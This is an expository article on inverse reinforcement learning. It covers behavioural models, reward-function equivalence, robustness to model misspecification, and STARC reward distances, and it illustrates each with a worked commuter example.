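# From Reward Equivalence to Graded Reward Error in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

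## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and what misspecification means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores every step an agent takes, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Economists similarly infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases, but they mostly study single choices, whereas IRL deals with sequences in which an action may bring reward only several steps later.

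Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it when a goal is hard to write down. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the example of training a language model to keep a polite tone. It is extremely difficult to write a score for politeness that no unintended behaviour can maximise, but much easier to show examples of politeness.

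An IRL algorithm infers a reward function from an agent's actions, so it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent with a given reward function would act. No simple model fits real people, so the assumption is always somewhat wrong. This kind of error is called misspecification. Theorists ask which errors in the model still let the algorithm infer a usable reward function, and what "usable" should mean.

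### Decision processes and the policy order

The usual setting is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, which keeps the total finite even though the process never stops. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

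A commuter with γ = 0.9 starts at home and has three actions. The direct train takes her to the office for a reward of 6, and cycling takes her there for 4. The third action is a faster route with a change of trains. With probability 0.75 she makes the connection and reaches the office for a reward of 8. Otherwise she misses it and ends up on a platform, with a reward of 0 for that step. From the platform, waiting for the next train gets her to the office late for a reward of 4. Her two other actions there are blunders that also take her to the office but earn −20 each. Once at the office she stays, and every further reward is 0.

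The expected return J(π) is the average discounted total that policy π collects:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A Q-value does the same accounting for a single decision. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and it satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ max over a' of Q*(S', a') ],

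where S' is the random next state. At home, the direct train has a Q-value of 6 and cycling has 4. The route with a change has 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (0 + 0.9 × 4) = 6.9, so it is the optimal action.

The policy order is the ranking of all policies by J. Besides identifying the best policies, it determines whether always taking the direct train beats always cycling, and whether either beats a policy of choosing between the other two routes by coin toss.

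### Three standard behavioural models

Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three assumptions about the agent.

Under *optimality*, the agent takes only actions that maximise Q*(s, a). If several actions tie, there are many optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by treating the full set of best actions in each state as the data and ignoring how often the agent chooses each one.

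Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ over a' of exp(βQ*(s, a')).

The positive number β sets how sharply she favours good actions. Some papers call it a temperature, although a higher β means less noise.

Under *maximal causal entropy*, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + αH(π(s_t)) ) ],

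where H is the Shannon entropy of her action probabilities and α > 0 weights the bonus. The solution looks like the Boltzmann formula, with π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), but it uses a different Q-value:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γα log Σ over a' of exp(Q_soft(S', a')/α) ].

The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum. It is higher in states with several good actions than in states with only one, so the modelled agent tends to avoid states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. Skalse and Abate defend this as a model of bounded rationality, using a choice of train routes much like the commuter's. Someone who knows she makes mistakes may prefer the direct connection even when the other route would be slightly faster if she made none.

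The commuter's choices at home under each model, with β = 1 and α = 1, come out as follows.

| Action at home | Q* | Optimality | Boltzmann | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change trains | 6.9 | 100% | 68% | 63% |
| Direct train | 6 | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| Cycle | 4 | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The five-point difference between the last two columns comes entirely from the platform, where two of the three actions are blunders. The Boltzmann formula assigns the platform the value of its best action, while the causal-entropy formula assigns it a lower value because it leaves no room for error. In other environments, this reduction can be large enough to make a suboptimal action the most likely one, which never happens under Boltzmann rationality.

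### The abstract learner

IRL algorithms differ a great deal in their details, and the theory sets those details aside. In Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a behavioural model is simply a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The agent has a true reward function R*, and her actual behaviour follows some model g, so the data are the policy g(R*). The learner assumes a model f, which may differ from g. It looks for a reward function that would have produced the same policy if f were true, and settles on any R_h for which

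f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model is correctly specified if f and g are the same function, and misspecified otherwise. Because f depends on the transition function and the discount rate, a learner that models the noise correctly but uses the wrong discount rate also has a misspecified model.

This describes the limit of unlimited data. A real algorithm sees a finite number of journeys to work and has to estimate the 68, 28 and 4 per cent, but the abstract learner knows them exactly, so more observation could not correct its errors. The word "any" also matters, because when many reward functions fit the data, the theory assumes nothing about which one the algorithm picks. A guarantee therefore has to hold for all of them.

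### Changes to the reward that keep the policy order

Many reward functions usually do fit. Three kinds of change explain most of the slack.

*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. If the platform has a potential of 10 and the other states 0, missing the connection earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 0, and waiting for the next train earns 4 − 10 = −6 instead of 4. The discounted total along that path is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 before shaping and 9 + 0.9 × (−6) = 3.6 after. In general, after discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the total falls only by the starting state's potential. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over starting states. Adding a constant to all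 rewards is a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to the reward of each step.

*S'-redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Changing trains gives a reward of 8 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, an average of 6. Rewards of 7 and 3 also average 6, so every policy's expected return stays the same. The reward for a step that cannot happen can take any value. For example, the direct train never leads to the platform, so a reward of a million for that step would change nothing.

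*Positive scaling* multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Multiplying by 10 changes the Q-values at home from 6.9, 6 and 4 to 69, 60 and 40. Every return grows tenfold, so the ranking does not change.

Skalse and Abate proved in their 2023 paper that, for a given environment and discount rate, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

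It is easy to check that the three changes preserve the order. The converse is harder to prove, and Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a proof. It represents each policy by a list of the discounted number of times the policy makes each possible step. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that step and adding the results gives J(π), so J is a linear function of the list. Two linear functions J₁ and J₂ that rank all the lists identically must satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b, where a > 0. Scaling accounts for a and shaping for b.

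We can find every change that leaves J unchanged by counting dimensions. The commuter's process has 3 states and 3 actions, so a reward function consists of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers. S'-redistribution can vary them in 18 independent directions and potential shaping in 3 more, which leaves 6. A policy also has 6 free numbers, two probabilities in each of three states, and the lists of step counts span a space of exactly that dimension, so no other independent change leaves J unchanged.

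### What a correct model can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that if the model is right, so that f = g, a Boltzmann policy and a causal-entropy policy each determine the reward function up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

The Boltzmann case shows why. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of changing trains and taking the direct train is β times the gap between their Q-values. Here the logarithm of 0.684/0.278 is 0.9, which is 6.9 − 6. The learner can recover all such gaps within a state, but not the overall level of the Q-values, which shaping changes, or how an action's reward is split between next states, which does not affect the Q-value. If it knows β, it can also recover the scale of the rewards, because scale changes behaviour. Multiplying the commuter's rewards by 10 would raise her rate of changing trains from 68 per cent to more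 than 99.9 per cent.

Since shaping and S'-redistribution both preserve the policy order, a learner with the right model of a noisy agent gets the whole order right. The noise in a Boltzmann agent's behaviour is informative because its size depends on how much better one action is than another. The learner can infer less from an optimal agent. If it sees her change trains every day, it cannot tell whether cycling is worth 4 or 6.5, and so whether she would rather cycle or take the direct train. Skalse and Abate proved that, except when there is only one state and two actions, there are always reward functions with the same optimal actions but different policy orders.

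This guarantee has limits even without misspecification. A learner that sees only the agent's journeys, and not its policy, learns nothing about states the agent never enters, and an optimal agent may avoid many states. The guarantee also covers only the environment and discount rate under which the learner observed the agent, and it assumes exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that for agents who discount in other ways, such as the hyperbolic pattern psychologists often find in people, IRL in general cannot infer enough to identify even the correct optimal policy.

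### When a wrong reward function does harm

Better behavioural models reduce misspecification, and researchers have built hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk into theirs. But nobody expects to eliminate misspecification, because that would take a complete account of how human wants produce human actions. Skalse and Abate point out that such an account would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Researchers could instead learn the behavioural model from data, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions are always available to an algorithm that learns the model and the reward function together from one stream of behaviour and prefers the simplest joint explanation.

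How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Some people use IRL to build a machine that imitates a demonstrator. Others use it to learn what someone prefers, perhaps so that a machine can act on her behalf in ways she never demonstrated.

Suppose the commuter follows the causal-entropy model with α = 1, but the learner assumes she is a Boltzmann agent with β = 1. The learner observes her choosing the three options 63, 33 and 4 per cent of the time. Using the wrong formula, it infers that changing trains is worth about 0.65 more than the direct train, when the true gap is 0.9. This mistake is harmless for imitation. Applying the same wrong model to the inferred reward R_h gives f(R_h), which equals g(R*) by construction, so the copy behaves exactly as she does.

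They do not cancel once someone uses R_h to choose for her. Suppose one policy always takes the direct train, while a mixed policy changes trains 72 per cent of the time and cycles otherwise, waiting sensibly on the platform when it has to. The mixed policy is better under her true rewards, 6.09 against 6, but worse under the inferred rewards, 5.91 against 6, so the learner ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

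R_h is also not very wrong. The best policy under R_h is still her best policy, and choosing between any two policies by R_h never loses her more than 0.25, in an environment where the best policy earns 6.9 and the worst 1.5. A standard that accepts only reward functions with exactly the right policy order rejects both R_h and a reward function that ranks every policy backwards. A standard based on a distance could distinguish the two, but someone has to choose the distance and decide how large it can be before the error matters.

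## Robustness defined by equivalence of reward functions

Early work on misspecification looked at particular mistakes. In 2020, for example, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied learners that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In 2023, Skalse and Abate considered every possible mistake. Given the behavioural model f that a learner assumes, they asked for all the models g that could have produced the data without misleading the learner.

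This definition of robustness first requires deciding which reward functions are equally good. A partition P sorts all reward functions into classes, with each function in exactly one class. An inferred reward function is acceptable if it is in the same class as the true one.

### The four conditions

A model f is P-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P.
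2. Every policy that g can produce is also a policy that f can produce.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P.
4. f and g are different functions.

The learner settles on some R_h with f(R_h) = g(R*). Condition 1 is the most important condition because it puts every such R_h in the same class as R*.

Condition 2 ensures that the observed behaviour is possible under the learner's model. A Boltzmann agent takes every action with positive probability, so if the learner assumes a Boltzmann agent and the real commuter never cycles, no reward function fits her behaviour exactly. What the learner does then depends on the algorithm. Skalse and Abate wanted results that hold for all algorithms, so they exclude this case. They add that most sensible algorithms would treat the missing action as a very rare one, so it should usually be possible to drop the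 condition.

Condition 3 requires the learner to succeed when its model f is correct. Although the data come from g, without this condition a model could satisfy the definition by luck. The 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate gives an example with four reward functions, where R₁ and R₂ are in one class and R₃ and R₄ are in another. The model f assigns the same policy to R₂ and R₃, so a learner that observed this policy could not tell which class was correct. The real agent acts as f predicts for R₁ when her reward function is R₂, and as f predicts for R₄ when it is R₃. The learner therefore always infers the right class, but only because the agent happens never to follow the ambiguous policy.

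Condition 4 just says that there is some misspecification to be robust to.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that P-robustness does not depend on how an algorithm chooses among the reward functions that fit. Condition 1 is therefore not too strict, even for an algorithm that chooses simple reward functions, say, and might never return the bad ones. Suppose an algorithm chooses by a fixed rule and always finds the right class when its model is correct. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), it receives the same data in both cases and returns the same answer. That answer must be in the classes of both R₁ and R₂, so the two classes are the same. All the reward functions that fit a given policy are then in one class, so it does not matter which of them the algorithm picks.

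### Same optimal policies or same policy order

Skalse and Abate partition reward functions in two ways. OPT puts two reward functions in the same class if they have the same optimal policies, and ORD does so if they rank all policies in the same order. Both partitions depend on the transition function and the discount rate. ORD is stricter, because reward functions with the same policy order always have the same optimal policies. Someone who needs the reward function for only one calculation could instead partition reward functions by the result they give in that calculation.

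Reward functions in the same ORD class differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. OPT allows many more changes. We can pick any new value ψ(s) for each state and then choose any rewards for which

E[ R(s, a, S') + γψ(S') ] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The other actions can fall short of ψ(s) by any amount. Raising the commuter's reward for cycling from 4 to 6.5, which alters the policy order but not the optimal policy, is a change of this kind.

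The two partitions also differ greatly in the number of classes. A reward function's OPT class depends only on which actions are optimal in each state. Three actions have seven non-empty subsets, so the commuter's process, with its three states, has 7³ = 343 OPT classes but infinitely many ORD classes.

### The composition lemma

Checking condition 1 directly would mean comparing every pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate avoid this with a lemma. Suppose that f satisfies condition 3 and that f and g are different. Then f is P-robust to misspecification with g if and only if there is a transformation t, which turns each reward function into another, such that for every R

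g(R) = f(t(R)), and t(R) is in the same class of P as R.

The first equation, usually written g = f∘t, means that the agent acts exactly as the assumed model predicts for another agent with a different but equivalent reward function.

To prove one direction, suppose f is P-robust to g, and take any reward function R. By condition 2, f can produce the policy g(R), so there is at least one reward function R' with f(R') = g(R). Choosing one such R' as t(R) for every R gives a transformation t with g = f∘t. Since f(t(R)) = g(R), condition 1 implies that t(R) and R are in the same class.

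For the other direction, suppose g = f∘t and t maps every reward function to one in the same class. Then f produces every policy that g produces, which is condition 2. For condition 1, suppose f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so by condition 3, R₁ is in the same class as t(R₂), which is in the same class as R₂. We assumed conditions 3 and 4 at the start, so this completes the proof.

The lemma lets us calculate which errors are tolerable. We take all the transformations that keep each reward function in its class under P, apply f after each transformation, and obtain every model g to which f is P-robust.

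### What each standard model tolerates

For a learner that knows the right transition function and discount rate, the results are as follows.

| Assumed model | Agents for which OPT-robust | Agents for which ORD-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any that take every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | Boltzmann agents with a different β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Causal-entropy agents with a different α |
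| Optimality | None | None |

*Boltzmann rationality and the optimal policies.* A Boltzmann learner assumes that the agent's most frequent actions are the optimal ones. If they are, the learner identifies the optimal actions correctly, no matter how often the agent takes each of her other actions. Suppose the commuter's best option is changing trains, and she does this 90 per cent of the time, takes the direct train 5 per cent of the time and cycles 5 per cent of the time. The learner wrongly infers that the direct train and cycling are equally good, but correctly infers that changing trains is best. When several actions tie for best, the agent must take all of them equally often, or the learner will wrongly infer that some are better than others.

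The requirement is also necessary. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the Boltzmann policy of some reward function, so the learner can fit such behaviour exactly. If the agent takes a suboptimal action most often, the learner will infer a reward function that makes that action optimal.

This is why the Boltzmann model is not OPT-robust to causal-entropy agents. With the commuter's original rewards, a Boltzmann learner that observes a causal-entropy agent still finds the right optimal policy. But if the direct train earned 6.7 instead of 6, changing trains would still be optimal at 6.9, while a causal-entropy agent with α = 1 would take the direct train 49 per cent of the time and change trains 47 per cent. The Boltzmann learner would wrongly infer that the direct train is optimal. P-robustness requires success for every reward function, so this one failure is enough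 to rule it out.

*Boltzmann rationality and the policy order.* To use the lemma, we apply potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling to the reward function and see how the Boltzmann policy changes. The first two leave it unchanged. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies every Q-value by c, which has the same effect on the policy as replacing β with cβ. A wrong β is therefore the only error that leaves the policy order intact. If the commuter has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers a gap of 1.8 between changing trains and the direct train when the true gap is 0.9. The learner doubles all the other gaps too, so the order stays the same.

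The true β can depend on the agent's reward function, since a person might concentrate harder when more is at stake, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose the commuter has β = 1 at home but is tired by the time she reaches the platform, where she has β = 0.5. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that a blunder on the platform loses her 12 units of reward, when it really loses her 24. A policy of always changing trains and blundering on one in five visits to the platform earns 5.82, which is less than the 6 she gets from the direct train. The learner ranks this policy above the direct train because it underestimates the loss from blunders. It still identifies the optimal policy correctly, because she takes the best action most often in both places.

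*Maximal causal entropy.* The reasoning about the policy order is similar. Multiplying the rewards by c changes the agent's objective to

E[ Σ γ^t ( cR + αH ) ] = c · E[ Σ γ^t ( R + (α/c)H ) ].

The policy that maximises this objective is the one for the original rewards with weight α/c. So a wrong weight on randomness does not affect the inferred policy order, but any other error can. For OPT, the lemma still gives an answer in principle. Each policy the agent follows must be the causal-entropy policy of some reward function that has the same optimal policies as the agent's own. Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive way to express this as a property of g, so they did not state it as a theorem.

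Both models tolerate errors of scale for a general reason. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate considered any model whose policies change continuously with the reward function and always give every action a positive probability. Suppose that scaling the rewards never changes the policy such a model assigns. Then we can shrink the rewards towards zero, and by continuity the policy must be the one the model assigns when all rewards are zero. Since this holds for any initial rewards, the model assigns the same policy to every reward function and is useless for inference. The policy of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale for some reward functions, even though scale has no effect on the policy order. If the model otherwise identifies the order correctly, it will tolerate errors that amount to a change of scale.

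*Optimality.* A learner that assumes optimality observes only which actions the agent treats as optimal. The commuter's process has 343 possible observations and infinitely many policy orders, so many different orders must lead to the same observation. The optimality model therefore fails condition 3 for ORD, both in this process and in all but the smallest processes.

For OPT, the model passes condition 3 but fails because any transformation that stays within an OPT class keeps the same actions optimal, so applying it first doesn't change the model's predictions. The lemma then gives g = f, which means there is no misspecification. If the agent departs from optimality for even one reward function, in a way the learner could mistake for optimal behaviour, the learner gets the optimal policies wrong.

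### Errors about the environment or the discount rate

The results so far assume that the learner knows the true transition function and discount rate. Skalse and Abate also proved that if the learner is wrong about either, the standard models are not even OPT-robust, however small the error. For the discount rate, the theorem covers every model whose policies do not change under potential shaping with the model's own discount rate. For the transition function, it covers every model whose policies do not change under S'-redistribution with the model's own transition function. All three standard models have both properties. The only requirement on the environment applies to the discount rate result, which needs the agent's actions to have some influence on which state comes next.

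Suppose the commuter discounts at 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits her behaviour is almost right, differing from her true rewards only in that missing the connection earns 0.04 instead of 0. The extra 0.04 offsets the heavier discounting of her late arrival, because 0.04 + 0.89 × 4 = 3.6, the same as the true value of 0.9 × 4.

But the learner cannot distinguish this reward function from others that differ from it by potential shaping at 0.89. With a potential of 400 on the platform, the reward is 356.04 for missing the connection and −396 for waiting for the next train. Under the learner's discount rate of 0.89, the total is still 356.04 − 0.89 × 396 = 3.6, so the shaped reward function fits her behaviour just as well. Under her real discount rate of 0.9, the total is 356.04 − 0.9 × 396 = −0.36. Changing trains is then worth 6 − 0.25 × 0.36 = 5.91, so the direct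 train, which is worth 6, appears optimal.

Making the error smaller does not help. If the learner assumes 0.8999, a potential of 40,000 has much the same effect.

We could instead judge the optimal policies under the learner's discount rate, but then the agent's behaviour would not determine which policies are optimal. Suppose the agent's discount rate is 0.9 and the learner's is 0.89. Two commuters whose rewards differ by potential shaping at 0.9 behave identically, but their rewards can have different optimal policies at 0.89, so no learner could be right about both of them. Under any third discount rate, both problems arise.

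A wrong transition function causes the same kind of problem. Suppose the learner believes that the commuter makes her connection with probability 0.76, when the true probability is 0.75. We can change any reward function that fits by adding 24 to the reward for making the connection and subtracting 76 from the reward for missing it. These changes cancel under the learner's probabilities, since 0.76 × 24 = 0.24 × 76. Under the true probabilities, they lower the expected reward of changing trains by 1, which is again enough to make the direct train look best.

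Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising. Researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell which rate produced a given policy.

The result can fail if we know more about the reward function. For example, if only one step in the whole process can earn a nonzero reward, shaping no longer produces rival explanations, and a wrong discount rate may do no harm because the discount rate then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Restricting the possible reward functions can also give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set with probability 1 − δ, and the algorithm returns a member of that set whenever one fits. If f is P-robust to g within the set, the learner finds the right class with probability at least 1 − δ.

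### Near misses and reversals

P-robustness either holds or fails, and very different errors can make it fail. Suppose the commuter has β = 1 at home and β = 0.99 on the platform, while the learner assumes β = 1 everywhere. The Boltzmann model is not ORD-robust to this difference, yet using the inferred rewards to choose between any two policies would never leave her more than 0.03 worse off.

The conclusion is the same if she behaves like a Boltzmann agent with every reward negated, so that the learner ranks all policies in reverse order.

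OPT has the same weakness. When the direct train earns 6.7 and the learner wrongly recommends it, the commuter loses 0.2. When the learner infers a reward function with every sign reversed, it recommends changing trains and then blundering on the platform, and she loses 5.4. OPT doesn't distinguish these errors, because in both cases the inferred reward function has the wrong optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate recognised this limitation in 2023 and suggested replacing the partition with a distance between reward functions, so that a theorem could bound the size of the error. They thought it would be especially interesting to re-examine the theorem on wrong discount rates and transition functions using a distance. They wrote that if the learner's discount rate and transition function were nearly correct, the inferred optimal policies and policy order would "presumably" be similar to the true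 ones. However, their later work with distances showed that even a tiny error in either can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function.

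## STARC metrics, a reward distance that tracks regret

A useful distance between reward functions should be small when one can safely replace the other, and zero when both rank all policies identically, even if the functions differ. An ordinary distance is zero only between identical objects. A pseudometric drops that rule but keeps the others: it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

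### Why Euclidean distance fails

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that the Euclidean distance between two reward functions can overstate or understate how much they differ. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, and it is the obvious choice because a reward function is a list of numbers. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan used it to measure reward error in their 2022 study of misspecification in IRL.

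If a reward function R gives at least two policies different returns, then multiplying it by a positive number c leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. But the distance between R and cR under a norm is |c − 1| times the norm of R, which grows without limit as c does. For any positive number ε, εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders, yet the distance between them shrinks to zero as ε does.

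For example, suppose an agent has three actions with rewards (1, 0, 0). The rewards (100, 0, 0) are 99 away from these but lead to exactly the same choices. The rewards (0.001, 0, 0) and (−0.001, 0, 0) are only 0.002 apart, but any action that is best under one is worst under the other. Potential shaping that gives the commuter's platform a potential of 10 also moves her rewards by more than 13 units without changing the order of any two policies.

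We could evaluate the inferred reward function without a distance, by checking it on held-out data or by training a policy on it and scoring that policy with the true rewards. Held-out data covers only some situations, and an agent that optimises the inferred rewards may end up in others. Training a policy takes a lot of computation, and when the policy does badly it is hard to tell whether the rewards or the training were at fault. Neither method gives a formula we could use in a proof.

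### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues start from the harm that a wrong reward function can do. Let R₁ be the true reward function and R₂ the inferred one, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. Suppose someone uses R₂ to choose between two policies and picks π₂ over π₁ because J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). Her regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), the true return she gives up. We divide this by the range of J₁, the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, to measure the loss relative to what was at stake. A normalised regret of 1 means that she chose the worst policy over the best. The worst-case regret is the largest normalised regret over all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

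A pseudometric d is *sound* if there is a positive constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires that any two trivial reward functions have distance zero. The range is on the right-hand side, which avoids dividing by a range of zero when R₁ is trivial.

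Soundness ensures that when the distance is small, the inferred rewards can't lead to a large loss. Completeness ensures that when the distance is large, some choice based on the inferred rewards could lose a lot. Euclidean distance has neither property. As ε shrinks, εR and −εR become arbitrarily close, but their worst-case regret stays at 1, so no U is large enough. As c grows, R and cR become arbitrarily far apart, but the regret stays at zero, so no L is small enough.

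We can apply the same test to the two partitions by setting the distance to 0 within a class and 1 between classes. The ORD distance is sound with U = 1, since replacing a reward function with another in its class never causes regret, and normalised regret never exceeds 1. But it is not complete, because it puts two reward functions in different classes at distance 1 even when they disagree very little. The OPT distance is also incomplete, and it is unsound because it can be 0 between reward functions that rank the suboptimal policies very differently.

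Any sound and complete distance is zero exactly when two reward functions order policies the same way. If the distance is zero, soundness implies that choosing between policies by R₂ never causes regret under R₁. By symmetry, choosing by R₁ never causes regret under R₂, so the two rewards must agree on every pair of policies. Conversely, if they agree on every pair, there is no regret, and completeness requires the distance to be zero. A sound and complete distance must therefore be zero exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

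### Building the distance

A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric removes the three irrelevant kinds of difference between reward functions, then measures what is left. The version that Skalse and Abate (2024) use as their standard in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* has three steps.

The first step replaces each reward function R with a canonical form c(R). This is the unique reward function with the smallest Euclidean norm among all those that differ from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

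With S'-redistribution alone, the commuter's two possible rewards for changing trains, 8 and 0, become 7.2 and 2.4, the shortest pair with the same expected value of 6. Rewards for impossible steps become zero. The full canonical form also uses the potentials that make the whole vector as short as possible.

The trivial reward functions, which are those that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from zero, form a linear subspace. The canonical form of R is what remains after we subtract R's orthogonal projection onto that subspace. In the commuter example, the canonical forms make up a 6-dimensional space.

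There is a second way to get a canonical form, which is easier to compute in large environments. Pick any policy π and keep it fixed. Let V^π(s) be the expected discounted total from state s when the agent follows π. Then set

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S') ].

Skalse and colleagues call this value-adjusted levelling. The canonical reward is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Suppose π takes the direct train from home and waits on the platform. Then home has a value of 6 and the platform has a value of 4. The canonical rewards at home are 0.9 for changing trains, 0 for the direct train and −2 for cycling. On the platform they are 0 for waiting and −24 for each blunder, and at the office they are all 0.

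Shaping lowers V^π(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the value terms cancel it. Redistribution has no effect because the formula uses only the average over next states. A program can estimate V^π and this average by sampling, without a formula for the transition function.

The second step removes scale by dividing c(R) by its norm. Every non-trivial reward function then has length 1 and lies on the surface of a sphere. Trivial reward functions stay at the origin because their canonical form is zero, which cannot be divided by its norm.

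The third step takes half the Euclidean distance between the two results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart, so halving keeps the distance between 0 and 1.

The STARC definition also allows other choices. The canonical form can be any that is linear in R and removes shaping and S'-redistribution and nothing else, the division can use any norm, and the final distance can be any that stays within constant factors of a norm. For example, we could divide by the range max J − min J, which works as a norm on canonical forms because it is zero only for trivial reward functions. The best and worst policies under any nontrivial reward function would then differ in expected return by exactly 1.

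### Reading the scale

For two non-trivial reward functions, the distance is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their canonical forms. It is 0 when the canonical forms point the same way, which means the reward functions order policies identically, and 1 when they point in opposite directions, which means the order is reversed.

The distance between a trivial reward function and any non-trivial one is exactly 0.5, because the centre of the sphere is one radius from its surface. An inferred reward function that is indifferent between all policies, and so contains no information, therefore scores 0.5. Two non-trivial reward functions are also 0.5 apart when the angle between them is 60 degrees, but they still agree to some extent. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between roughly orthogonal reward functions, but their formula gives √2/2, or about 0.71, for a right angle. Two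 reward functions with nothing in common are therefore usually nearer 0.71 than 0.5.

### An example with three actions

A process with one state and three actions has only one possible next state, so S'-redistribution leaves the rewards unchanged. Shaping adds the same number to all three rewards, and the shortest vector this can produce is the one with a mean of zero. The canonical form is therefore the three rewards with their mean subtracted from each.

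A policy in this case is three probabilities, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing a lottery over three outcomes. Economists have long known that two utility functions rank all lotteries the same way if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Subtracting the reward's mean and then dividing by the norm removes the constant and the multiple.

Suppose the true rewards are (1, 0, 0). Their mean is 1/3, so the canonical form is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), with norm 0.82. For inferred rewards of (1, 0.1, 0), the mean is 0.37 and the canonical form is (0.63, −0.27, −0.37), with norm 0.78. The angle between the two canonical forms is 5.2 degrees, which gives a distance of about 0.045. The table adds two worse errors.

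| Inferred rewards | Canonical form | Distance from (1, 0, 0) | Worst-case regret | OPT class | ORD class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 0) | (0.63, −0.27, −0.37) | 0.045 | 10% | Same | Different |
| (1, 0.9, 0) | (0.37, 0.27, −0.63) | 0.46 | 90% | Same | Different |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 100% | Different | Different |

The first action is the only optimal one under the true rewards and under the inferred rewards in the first two rows, so OPT puts these three reward functions in the same class. ORD puts all four reward functions in different classes. Neither partition shows that the error in the second row is larger than the error in the first, but the distance is ten times greater for the second.

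Two policies show why the second error is so large. One always takes the second action, and the other takes the first action 90 per cent of the time and the third action otherwise. Both earn an average of 0.9 per step under the inferred rewards (1, 0.9, 0). Under the true rewards, the mixed policy still earns 0.9, but the policy that always takes the second action earns nothing. Someone who relied on the inferred rewards could therefore switch from the mixed policy to the other one and lose 90 per cent of the reward at stake.

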